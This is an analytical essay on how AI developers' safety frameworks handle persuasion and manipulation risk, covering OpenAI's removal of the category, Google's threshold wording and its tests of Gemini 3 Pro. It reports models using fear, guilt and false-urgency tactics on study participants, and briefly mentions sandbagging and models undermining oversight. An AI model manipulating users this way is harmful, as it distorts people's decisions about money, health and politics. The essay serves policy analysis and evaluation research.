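OpenAI gave two reasons for the removal in its new framework of April 15, 2025. It believed that many of the challenges around AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It also said that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

OpenAI also made a less noticeable change in the same document. It removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in how it ran the framework, and a Medium model could indeed be released just like a Low one. But every persuasion rating for these three models had been Medium, so even if OpenAI had kept the category, it would have had nothing to report until a model reached High, and it had no good way of telling when that would happen.

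OpenAI relied on its Model Spec, its limits on political uses and its misuse investigations in place of the category. It also planned to keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on emotional well-being. It pointed to its work on content provenance, meaning ways of showing where a piece of media came from. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry coalition that sets a provenance standard, and it supported provenance bills in Florida and California.

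These measures are reasonable, but they don't match the risk that OpenAI had been testing. Provenance helps most with faked photos and recordings, because their files can carry a record of their origin. It does much less for text, because anyone can copy a paragraph and paste it elsewhere without the record. A watermark on images also doesn't help a voter who is arguing with a chatbot posing as a neighbor. OpenAI's persuasion tests were mostly about text, and GPT-4o had reached Medium on text.

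The usage rules OpenAI cited are also mostly about politics, whereas the old category included scams, phishing and the extraction of secrets. OpenAI kept social engineering in the framework as part of long-range autonomy, but an ordinary romance scam doesn't fit there, so the investigators who look for misuse have to deal with it.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the next day that OpenAI would, as a result, stop assessing its models for this risk before release.

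### The argument over the removal

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, had thought including persuasion was one of the best things about the 2023 framework, because other labs' frameworks left it out. Mowshowitz could accept moving nuclear weapons to a lower tier, but objected that persuasion hadn't even become a Research Category.

OpenAI hasn't answered this directly. The omission implies that persuasion couldn't contribute to severe harm, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, 16 months earlier, of extreme persuasion as a weapon for controlling nation-states. OpenAI may have decided that a model that persuasive was implausible, or that the harm would be terrible but wouldn't count as deaths, injuries or economic damage. Either position would be respectable, but OpenAI stated neither. Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for the exclusion, the requirement that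 a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, but OpenAI's own sentence points to its definition of severe harm instead.

Mowshowitz also argued that society can't be expected to handle a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything. This seems right. Media literacy lessons might help people spot a crude fake, but by definition they wouldn't help much against a model at the Critical level. OpenAI's best reply is that no model was close to that level in 2025, which the company's own ratings support. If the danger is a long way off and troll farms are the current problem, it makes sense to focus on catching them.

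That reply is weak because a preparedness framework is supposed to detect a danger well before it arrives. OpenAI promises to review its categories when it learns something significant, but it had just stopped the regular tests that would provide that information. Reports of misuse can't replace those tests, because they show what people are doing with a model and not how persuasive it could be. OpenAI's continuing research on persuasion might replace them if the company runs it on each new model and publishes the results, but the framework doesn't commit the company to either.

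Mowshowitz also worries that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that it isn't dangerous, including the people whose job is to decide whether it is. OpenAI has a better answer to this worry. Its Research Categories include sandbagging, where a model performs differently in tests than it would in real use, and undermining safeguards, which covers deception and collusion with the AI systems that oversee it. These categories cover much, but not all, of what a persuasive model might do to its testers.

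Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, gave Goldman and Kahn a more neutral reading. Krishna thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue, or cover it in its existing guidelines on model development and usage restrictions. The framework's text suggests that OpenAI did both. Krishna added that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, where AI's persuasive power was "still a contested issue". This uncertainty partly supports OpenAI, since it's awkward to set a threshold for an effect that experts disagree about, but Research Categories are meant for this situation.

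Other critics were harsher. Oren Etzioni, the founder of a group that fights AI-manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said the decision ignored context, because persuasion can be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children or those who know little about AI. OpenAI could fairly respond that its framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths and that it handles risks to individual children elsewhere. But Radsch's point shows that whether persuasion belongs in the framework depends heavily on that choice of scale.

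Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as AI systems were "inching up" on them. The timing does look bad, since GPT-4.5 set a record in a manipulation game in February and OpenAI had removed the category by mid-April. But GPT-4.5 was also rated Medium for weapons, and OpenAI kept biological and chemical weapons on the list. A company trying to get rid of inconvenient risks would have had a better reason to drop those, since they were more likely to delay a release. The change fits at least as well with a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI didn't know how to measure the category and its risk levels never affected a decision.

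An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn did not name, made the best case for the removal. They thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than weapons or hacking. Persuasion can indeed do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which talking with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, and a strict limit on persuasive ability might rule out models that do this well.

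Ambivalence can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI expects some of the most transformative benefits of AI to come from the capabilities it tracks, such as biology, yet it still measures those capabilities and puts safeguards around their harmful uses. The difficulty of testing is the stronger argument, and OpenAI returned to it in 2026.

### Manipulation comes back in another document

OpenAI's compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 28, 2026, covers four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines this as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy.

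This improves on the old category in one way, because "distortion" implies something improper, while persuasion covered any change of belief. The examples are narrower, though, since they're all campaigns and nearly all political. A model that manipulates a lonely user into staying online could count as distorting human behavior, depending on how you read "strategic", but OpenAI doesn't mention this case.

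The treatment of manipulation is much thinner than that of the other three risks:

| Risk | Written tiers | Estimate of severity and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | Yes |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No |

OpenAI says its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area". It adds that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although it hasn't written one. This explanation is strange, because OpenAI had already published four levels of persuasion in 2023 and tested several models against them. It might well have decided, with good reason, that the old levels were bad, but it would be better to say so than to start again as if they had never existed.

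OpenAI has written three tiers for loss of control, even though it describes most of them as exploratory too and warns that they may evolve substantially. Its examples include a model that can insert flaws that survive expert review into software. It could have made a similar rough attempt for manipulation. One tier might cover a model that can keep up a false identity over weeks of conversation, and another a model that can run a hundred such identities and adapt when people become suspicious.

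The missing tiers matter because OpenAI uses tiers to decide whether a model is safe enough. Before release, its staff review the tiers for each risk, add a safety margin, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI won't release the model without more safeguards. That rule formally covers manipulation too, and OpenAI must document why it considers the risks acceptable. But with no tier to compare a model against and no estimate of how bad the harm could be, it's hard to see what result would lead OpenAI to judge the risk unacceptable.

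The return is also partial in a more basic sense, because OpenAI included manipulation in the new document it keeps for regulators but didn't put it back in its own Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new document, OpenAI said that the framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks.

### Is it better to wait and watch?

OpenAI's main argument in the 2026 document is that many manipulation risks are best handled by "system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", rather than by testing the model before release. Its example is influence operations, and the argument is fairly good for those.

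Besides a model, an influence campaign needs accounts, an audience and a topic that people already care about, and no laboratory test can reproduce those. Monitoring can also catch campaigns because they are repetitive. A request for 300 comments about the same hospital closure, in the voices of 300 different residents, looks suspicious. An investigator who finds one such account can look for others with the same payment details or habits, so one discovery may be enough to shut down the whole operation.

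Monitoring has limits even here. OpenAI can only watch its own services, so it can't see what happens after the operator copies the text elsewhere, and a company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can't monitor its use at all. Monitoring is also slow. If an influence campaign begins three weeks before an election and investigators take a month to find it, they will find it after the vote. Testing before release would at least help companies judge how much to worry and how many investigators to hire.

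The argument is a lot weaker for private conversations. Suppose a model has learned to keep people talking by making them feel guilty about leaving. OpenAI would have no network of accounts to trace, and the victims are ordinary customers who may not realize anything is wrong, so few will complain. OpenAI would have to find the problem by scanning personal conversations, which many users would reasonably object to.

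OpenAI would also get many false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 is manipulative, and that OpenAI's detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Someone would then have to read the roughly 10,000 flagged conversations and decide whether the chatbot in each was manipulative or just warm and slightly clingy.

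This kind of manipulation is the easiest to test in advance. The behavior comes from the model and takes place within a conversation, so researchers can simulate the user. Outside researchers already run related tests without access to a company's usage data. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a test of how often models follow instructions to persuade someone of something plainly harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, which was much worse than the 35% rate of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

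This test measures whether models are willing to try to convince people, not whether they would succeed. But it showed large differences between models, and a regression at Google that a company would surely want to know about before launch. The results would also have reflected well on OpenAI's recent models, though GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, was one of two models that did worse than Gemini 3 Pro.

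OpenAI could test models for manipulation before release and monitor them afterward, as it already does for cybersecurity, including for Astra. It could rely more on monitoring to detect campaigns and more on testing to learn what the model does in private.

### The rewrite and the team

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that had nothing to do with manipulation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, with stronger monitoring, alignment and security throughout training.

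The announcement doesn't mention persuasion or the manipulation of users. It discusses deception only as something a model might do to the company training it. The new monitoring looks for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. This focus makes sense as a response to a hacking incident. It doesn't suggest that OpenAI was reconsidering its 2025 decision on persuasion, although critics could raise the issue because OpenAI promised to involve outside organizations in the new approach.

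OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework as of early December 2026. When it declared Astra Critical on September 1, it was still using the version from April 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the safeguards the company currently uses during research, internal use and public release, but it isn't a new framework. So the April 2025 version, which leaves out persuasion, still applies.

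It is also somewhat unclear who at OpenAI would notice if that ought to change. The 2023 framework assigned a dedicated preparedness team to study catastrophic risks, including ones that weren't yet on the list. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*), but the *Financial Times* didn't withdraw its report.

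Constantin points out that nobody disputes that senior staff in different teams are responsible for different subjects. The dispute is over whether that arrangement still amounts to a preparedness team. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

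Those three areas are the three Tracked Categories. Leaders with one subject each will naturally spend their time on that subject, and the statement named nobody whose job is to consider whether manipulation, or anything else, should be a fourth category. However, a short statement to a journalist is limited evidence, and OpenAI still has investigators who look for influence operations.

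## Where frameworks set the threshold for manipulation

Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework on September 22, 2025, and wrote a Critical Capability Level for it. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier and still has no tiers for manipulation.

A model reaches Google's threshold for manipulation if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model" and must be one "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

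Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as covering models "so effective at persuasion that they're able to change users' beliefs". That description would include almost any decent chatbot, since people change their minds about small things whenever they ask one a question. Google's wording is narrower, but it's hard to tell how much narrower because Google defines very few of its terms.

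### The wording, phrase by phrase

Google's threshold uses the phrase "systematically and substantially" without saying what share of people a model has to affect for the effect to be systematic, or whether "substantially" refers to the average effect or the effect on individuals. Suppose researchers ask 100 people to rate their trust in vaccines from 0 to 100, then have them talk to a model that is trying to lower it. One model lowers everyone's rating by 3 points. Another lowers three people's ratings from 100 to 0 and has no effect on the other 97. The average drop is 3 points in both cases. The first model's effect is systematic but probably won't change what anyone does, while the second model's effect is drastic but limited to very few people. You could argue that both models meet Google's description or that neither does.

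Google's threshold refers to changes in "beliefs and behavior", which, read literally, requires a change in both. That would exclude a model that makes someone feel guilty enough to send money while they still suspect a scam, because only their behavior changes. It would also exclude a model that changes an opinion the person never acts on. If Google meant "or", both cases would count and the threshold would be a lot lower. The wording also affects testing, because it's much easier to ask people what they think than to find out what they later do.

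Google's threshold refers to "identified high stakes contexts," but the framework doesn't list these contexts or specify who identifies them. Elections, medical decisions and life savings are obvious candidates. Google says it has developed specific scenarios for each risk domain but doesn't include them in the framework. Leaving the list open lets Google add a context without rewriting the threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether a worrying test result came from a context the threshold covers.

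METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, defines harmful manipulation by its targets, "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". That definition would clearly cover a model that could talk one defense minister into a terrible decision. Google's wording would cover the same model only if Google had already identified that context.

Google's phrase "over the course of interactions with the model" suggests that the people being manipulated are the ones talking to the model. That describes a chatbot that poses as a local voter and chats with undecided people for weeks better than it describes a troll farm, where the people who read the posts never talk to the model that wrote them. Google could count reading a post as an interaction, but that would stretch the meaning of the word.

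Google's threshold for manipulation refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google doesn't define "severe", but a footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. This baseline is quite strict, because a model can reach the threshold even if it's no worse than the chatbots already on sale.

"Expected harm" also depends on things other than the model, such as how many people use it, who wants to misuse it and how quickly anyone responds. The same model could be below the threshold as a research demo and above it as the default assistant on a billion phones, which is odd for a threshold called a capability level. Google's threshold for biological and chemical weapons ends in almost the same words but, unlike the manipulation threshold, specifies whom the model would be helping ("low to medium resourced actors") and compares the help against reference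 scenarios.

Like Google, other companies are vague about their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and criticized thresholds that rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This vagueness is a bigger problem for manipulation than for hacking. People broadly agree on what a successful break-in looks like, so testers can fill in some of what the text leaves out, but there is much less agreement about what counts as a substantial change of belief.

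### What happens when a model reaches the level

To get early warning, Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each Critical Capability Level, in case a model passes the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the level and writes a response plan. If Google decides that the model is still far from the level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold. That's sensible if Google set the original threshold badly, but it means that an alert doesn't guarantee new safeguards.

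If the model reaches the level itself, Google has to do several things before releasing it:

1. Staff develop safeguards aimed at the capability. These might include training the model to refuse, monitoring, closing accounts, checking who users are and paying people to find jailbreaks.
2. They carry out a residual risk assessment, which estimates how much danger is left with the safeguards in place. It can take into account how easily someone could get around them, how widely Google plans to release the model and how often people have tried this kind of misuse before.
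3. They add a safety case, meaning an argument that reviewers can assess, for why the severe risk is now acceptably low.
4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

These steps apply to external release. Google can keep developing the model and using it internally in the meantime. That is reasonable when the risk is misuse, because a propagandist can't use a model that only Google's employees can reach.

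Google compares a model with a world without generative AI when deciding whether it reaches the level. When reviewers decide whether the model's safeguards are good enough, they can also consider what other companies' models can do. Suppose three competitors already sell equally manipulative chatbots with weak safeguards. Google's new model would still reach the level, but the reviewers could conclude that releasing it adds little risk. If every company reasons this way, each may be right that its own release adds little risk, but the public will still be exposed to four manipulative chatbots.

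In Google's defense, strict safeguards on only one of the four would annoy its customers and barely slow a determined propagandist, who would just use another. Google says some of its measures protect society only if the whole industry adopts similar ones. That's a good argument for common rules, but it also makes the consequence of reaching the threshold less predictable than the four steps suggest.

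It's also unclear who makes the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes much of the framework's latest version but calls its governance section thin. Google doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### Why Google recommends only modest security

Google also recommends a level of security for any model that reaches the threshold, to stop people from stealing or tampering with its weights. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model where Google can't monitor it.

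For manipulation, Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+. This starts from the second level of a scale developed by the research organization RAND and adds measures such as background checks and a round-the-clock response team to protect against insiders and well-funded non-government groups. Google recommends Levels 3 and 4 at the thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research.

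Google's reasons for not going higher are that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

The point about speed is fairly good. Someone who steals a manipulative model still has to find people to use it on and talk to them for days or weeks. That leaves time for journalists to expose the operation, or for social media companies to remove the accounts. There might be no time to stop an engineered virus once it's out. However, Google recommends the same Level 2+ security for biological weapons, reasoning instead that the people a model would help most are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. So the security it recommends for manipulation is no weaker than for the other kinds of misuse, even though the harm is slower.

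The argument from social defenses is weaker. Google doesn't name any, and most of them depend on someone noticing the manipulation, which is hard in private conversations. The argument may also count these defenses twice. Expected harm should already allow for them, so Google expects a model that reaches the threshold to do severe harm despite them. Google could reply that people would build new defenses after a theft, but it makes that argument explicitly only for cyber attacks, not for manipulation.

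Google also doesn't mention governments here, although in its reasons for the cyber threshold it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that reaches it. States also run influence operations, and they are among those most capable of stealing a model. They may not need to steal one if they can use a downloadable model or build their own, but Google doesn't say in the framework whether it considered this.

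### What the level leaves out

The first two versions of the framework, published in May 2024 and February 2025, did not include manipulation. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that version 3.0 added it and said the addition builds on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google kept the sentence word for word and raised the recommended security from Level 2 to Level 2+.

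Google has labeled its manipulation level "exploratory" from the start and warns that it may change substantially. The level still falls under the same release rules as weapons and hacking, although Google DeepMind (2026) described its purpose as helping to "track models" whose capabilities people could misuse, which sounds more like a research project than a barrier to release. In version 3.0, Google also marked its misalignment levels as exploratory, but it stated that those were illustrative and had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. It made no such exception for manipulation. Google has since established its misalignment levels more firmly, and manipulation is now the only level still labeled exploratory.

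Manipulation also lacks a Tracked Capability Level, Google's lower tier, which weakens the company's release rule. Google considers a model acceptable to release if it has reached neither kind of level, because it "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. That reasoning works for biological weapons, where Google has defined a level for each degree of harm. For manipulation, Google has defined a level only for severe harm, so a model that stays below it probably won't cause severe harm but might still cause significant harm.

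Google could quickly write a lower level for manipulation by copying the one for weapons, which differs from the higher weapons level mainly in the phrase "significant but not severe." The copy would have the same vague boundary between levels, which the GovAI post criticizes. It would still commit Google to assessing a model that could, for example, run a very effective romance scam but not threaten a country.

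Google limits the domain to misuse by threat actors, which excludes some cases that fit the threshold's wording. A chatbot that persuades thousands of users to stop taking psychiatric medication could qualify if a hostile group had set it up to do that, but not if the behavior arose unintentionally in training.

### What other developers have

Anthropic covers harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework but not in the four thresholds of its separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. When it announced the framework in December 2025, it listed the risks as cyber attacks, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic was describing the framework on its Transparency Hub as covering harmful manipulation too, with a "tiered system" for evaluating models against its risk categories and an approach to mitigations. The description doesn't include the wording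 of the manipulation tiers, so readers can't tell from it how manipulative a model must be to move up a tier.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI were among the twelve companies in METR's December 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None of the four listed manipulation.

Meta does have a working threshold for other risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares nine developers, Meta couldn't rule out that its Muse Spark model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. So it treated the model as "high risk" until safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". A similar rule for manipulation would be demanding, because it's very hard to rule out that a fluent chatbot could help a propagandist.

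xAI tests its models for "concerning propensities" as well as for dangerous knowledge, and manipulative behavior would fit naturally under that heading. But the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's report on Grok 4.1 didn't assign the model a risk tier, so readers can't see what the results meant for its release.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, goes further than any of these four. Its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI, makes persuasion and manipulation a main risk category. A model that crosses a "yellow line", an early warning threshold, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Crossing a "red line" means suspending development or deployment. The yellow line serves roughly the same purpose as a Tracked Capability Level for manipulation would at Google.

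| Developer and document | Names manipulation? | Threshold? | Consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Yes | One, exploratory | Safety case and risk review before external release; recommended security level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Not as a category | No | No |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (as described in July 2026) | Yes | Tiered system | Mitigations |
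| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | No | Only the general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk |
| NVIDIA (as of December 2025) | Yes | No | None tied to a threshold |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (as of December 2025) | No | No | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Yes | Yellow and red lines | Stronger safeguards, then suspension |

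Anthropic and OpenAI cover manipulation only in the documents they wrote to meet legal requirements. Google has so far kept a single framework, so its manipulation threshold is in its main safety policy.

### What a usable threshold would need

METR's template has a good example of a precise threshold, though it's for hacking. A model reaches the tier when it can solve cyber challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate. METR warns that its tiers are only illustrations and that the safeguards attached to them may not be enough. But two teams testing the same model against this threshold would probably reach the same answer, which is unlikely with Google's threshold for manipulation.

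A comparable threshold for manipulation could use a test in which researchers give volunteers money to keep or invest and instruct a model to promote a fake investment by any means. The model would reach the threshold if at least 10% of adults invested after two weeks of conversation, compared with 2% of those who only read a leaflet, and if most of the investors in the conversation group still wanted to stay in a month later. The numbers are invented and other scenarios are possible, but this one specifies details that Google's wording leaves open.

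A good threshold specifies the population it applies to. "Adults" may be too broad, because averages hide the effect on the people most at risk. If a model manipulates one in five of the loneliest 5% of users and nobody else, its success rate across all users is only 1%, which would look harmless in a test on the general public. A good threshold would therefore include a separate figure for people who are easier to exploit, even though it's harder to test on them ethically.

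A manipulation threshold needs a number for the size of the effect and something to compare it with. OpenAI already does this in biology. The Future of Life Institute's account of the GPT-5.5 tests includes a set of lab troubleshooting questions on which an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, so the model's score can be compared with an expert's. For manipulation, the comparison could be a leaflet, an honest chatbot or a skilled human con artist, and the choice greatly affects how alarming the result looks.

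The threshold also determines how expensive the test is. Researchers need about 200 people in each group to tell 10% from 2% reliably, but nearly 4,000 in each to tell 3% from 2%. A company that sets its threshold at a small effect but runs a small study will usually miss an effect of that size.

**Duration** covers both how long people talk to the model and how long the effect lasts. A ten-minute chat can't show whether a model is good at building trust over a month. An effect that fades within days may not matter much for an election months away, but it matters a great deal if people have already sent money because of it.

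The hardest part is the **link to harm**. If people are ten times more careful with their own money, the model's 8-point advantage over the leaflet shrinks to 0.8 points. If each victim loses $5,000, a scam would then have to reach 25 million people to do $1 billion of damage, the single-incident loss that OpenAI's compliance framework uses as a marker of severe harm. Holding two weeks of conversation with that many people may not be realistic for a criminal group today, but that depends on computing costs and fake accounts, and people can look for evidence on both. Elections need a different calculation. If a campaign talks to a million voters and 0.5% of them switch sides, the gap between the candidates changes by 10,000 votes, which is enough to change the result of some elections but not most.

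Any such number will be somewhat arbitrary, and a company could train a model to do well on one fake investment test while it stays manipulative elsewhere. So it would make sense to keep the test private, use several scenarios and let experts overrule a reassuring score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no clear mapping between OpenAI's written thresholds and specific tests, even for better-established risks such as biology and hacking. But OpenAI set numerical cut-offs for persuasion before it tested GPT-4o in 2024, so a company can commit to a figure for manipulation before it sees the results.

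## How models are tested for manipulation

Researchers mostly test models for manipulation by having them talk to volunteers and checking whether those people change their minds, or by having them talk to other AI models that play people. Google DeepMind has done both, and it uses the results to decide whether a model has reached the company's manipulation threshold. Outside researchers have also run experiments with volunteers, and two from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, AI beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In the other, a chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against its users' views and barely changed them.

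### How Google's test works

In March 2026 Google announced a study of 10,101 people in three countries. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. The finance version went like this:

1. Google recruited people through crowd-work websites, which offer small online jobs for pay. Across all three topics, 3,749 were in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Google told the finance group that they were trying out an AI investment platform.
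2. Each person split an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, which recorded their starting view.
3. Google randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. Some read cards that favored one fund. Others chatted with a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one fund, and instructions not to invent facts or deceive. The rest chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Each chat lasted at least five exchanges.
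4. Everyone split the $1,000 again.
5. People then faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could ask to speak to a financial adviser, and they could keep a $1 bonus or stake it on the strategy they had just chosen.
6. After a survey, Google debriefed everyone with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Participants learned that no investment had taken place.

In the health version, people chose between two made-up supplements. In the policy version, they gave their view on an issue such as police use of facial recognition, and could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a made-up campaign group.

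Google measures success by "efficacy", which is how far the model changes what people believe or do compared with the cards. The percentages below come from the paper's counts. The "switched" rows include only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
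| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Google reports these results as odds ratios. Among people who discussed funds with the manipulative model, 327 switched and 175 didn't, so the odds of switching were 327/175, or 1.87. In the card group, 153 switched and 282 didn't, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean people were as likely to switch with the model as with the cards.

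The model clearly changed what people did with imaginary money. It had a smaller effect on what they did with real money, and the differences in spending for policy and health could be due to chance. The cards worked unusually well for health, perhaps because Google presented them as reviews from other users, and this made it harder for the model to outperform them.

The study shows more about persuasion than about manipulation. Google did not test an honest chatbot that gave balanced advice, so some of the gap between the chatbots and the cards may exist because conversation is more engaging than reading. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in finance, where people could ask about details they didn't understand. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, however the model produced it.

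The results also varied by country. People in India were more willing than people in the US or UK to spend money on the supplements, even though the conversations strengthened their existing preferences less often. A company that tested only Americans' opinions would miss these differences.

### How often a model tries, and how often it works

Google also measured propensity, meaning how often the model attempts manipulation. Its researchers chose eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and blaming an out-group. Another AI model then checked the policy conversations and marked each reply that used at least one of these tactics. It marked 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% from the model with only a hidden goal.

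The 8.8% figure is arguably more worrying, because Google had instructed that model not to deceive anyone. A business that asks a chatbot to promote a product might get a sales pitch that appeals to fear and guilt, even if it never asked for those tactics.

However, using these tactics more than three times as often didn't make the model noticeably more persuasive about policy. It got 49% of its opponents to switch sides instead of 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't reliably predict efficacy, so developers should test both. The evidence for this is good for policy but weaker for other topics. In health conversations, telling the model to manipulate raised the switching rate from 41% to 55%. Google counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so the study can't show whether more frequent manipulation caused that rise.

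Some tactics might backfire. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on institutions such as the media. These are only correlations, though, and the causation could run the other way if a model appeals to guilt because the person has already refused to change their mind.

Counting the tactics is also difficult. The AI judge was right on about 95% of the clear examples that experts had labeled, but it matched human reviewers on only 57% of a set of hard cases. Experts who reviewed a small sample of the hard cases agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would predict. This isn't very surprising, because "this offer ends on Friday" can be manipulation or useful information, depending on whether it's true.

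### What Google concluded about Gemini 3 Pro

Google had already used a smaller version of this test to decide whether it could release Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot told to persuade them and 189 read cards. The model was more effective than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached the manipulation threshold and that its results "did not near" the alert threshold.

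This is reasonable evidence against a sudden jump in ability, but a study this small could miss a moderate one. Researchers need nearly 400 people per model to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who change their minds. Google's study had 421 people in the chatbot condition, so it could detect a rise of that size at best. Google also doesn't state the numerical alert threshold in the report, so readers can't tell how far below it the model was.

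Google found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help someone reach a decision. Google saw no sign that the extra attempts made the model more effective, and said it would keep monitoring the behavior and explore further safeguards. The newer model also did worse on FAR.AI's test of harmful persuasion, which measured refusals.

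The increase had little bearing on the threshold because Google relied mainly on efficacy, explaining that the threshold concerns misuse. That makes sense when the user is a propagandist, who will tell the model to manipulate people anyway. But propensity matters a lot for ordinary users. If a chatbot tries to manipulate people twice as often over the same number of conversations, and each attempt is as likely to work as before, it will manipulate twice as many people. A test of efficacy alone won't show any change.

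Google also had outside testers send Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. They found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. This helps show whether the model would write propaganda, but not whether the propaganda would persuade people.

The decision on Gemini 3 Pro is now a year old, so it is weak evidence about Google's current models. Other developers have started to assess this risk too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an assessment under the company's framework that covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyber attacks. Four months earlier, METR had found no such category at xAI in its comparison.

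### Testing on simulated people

Experiments with volunteers take time, and a developer may produce many versions of a model before release. It's much quicker to have the model talk to another AI that plays the user.

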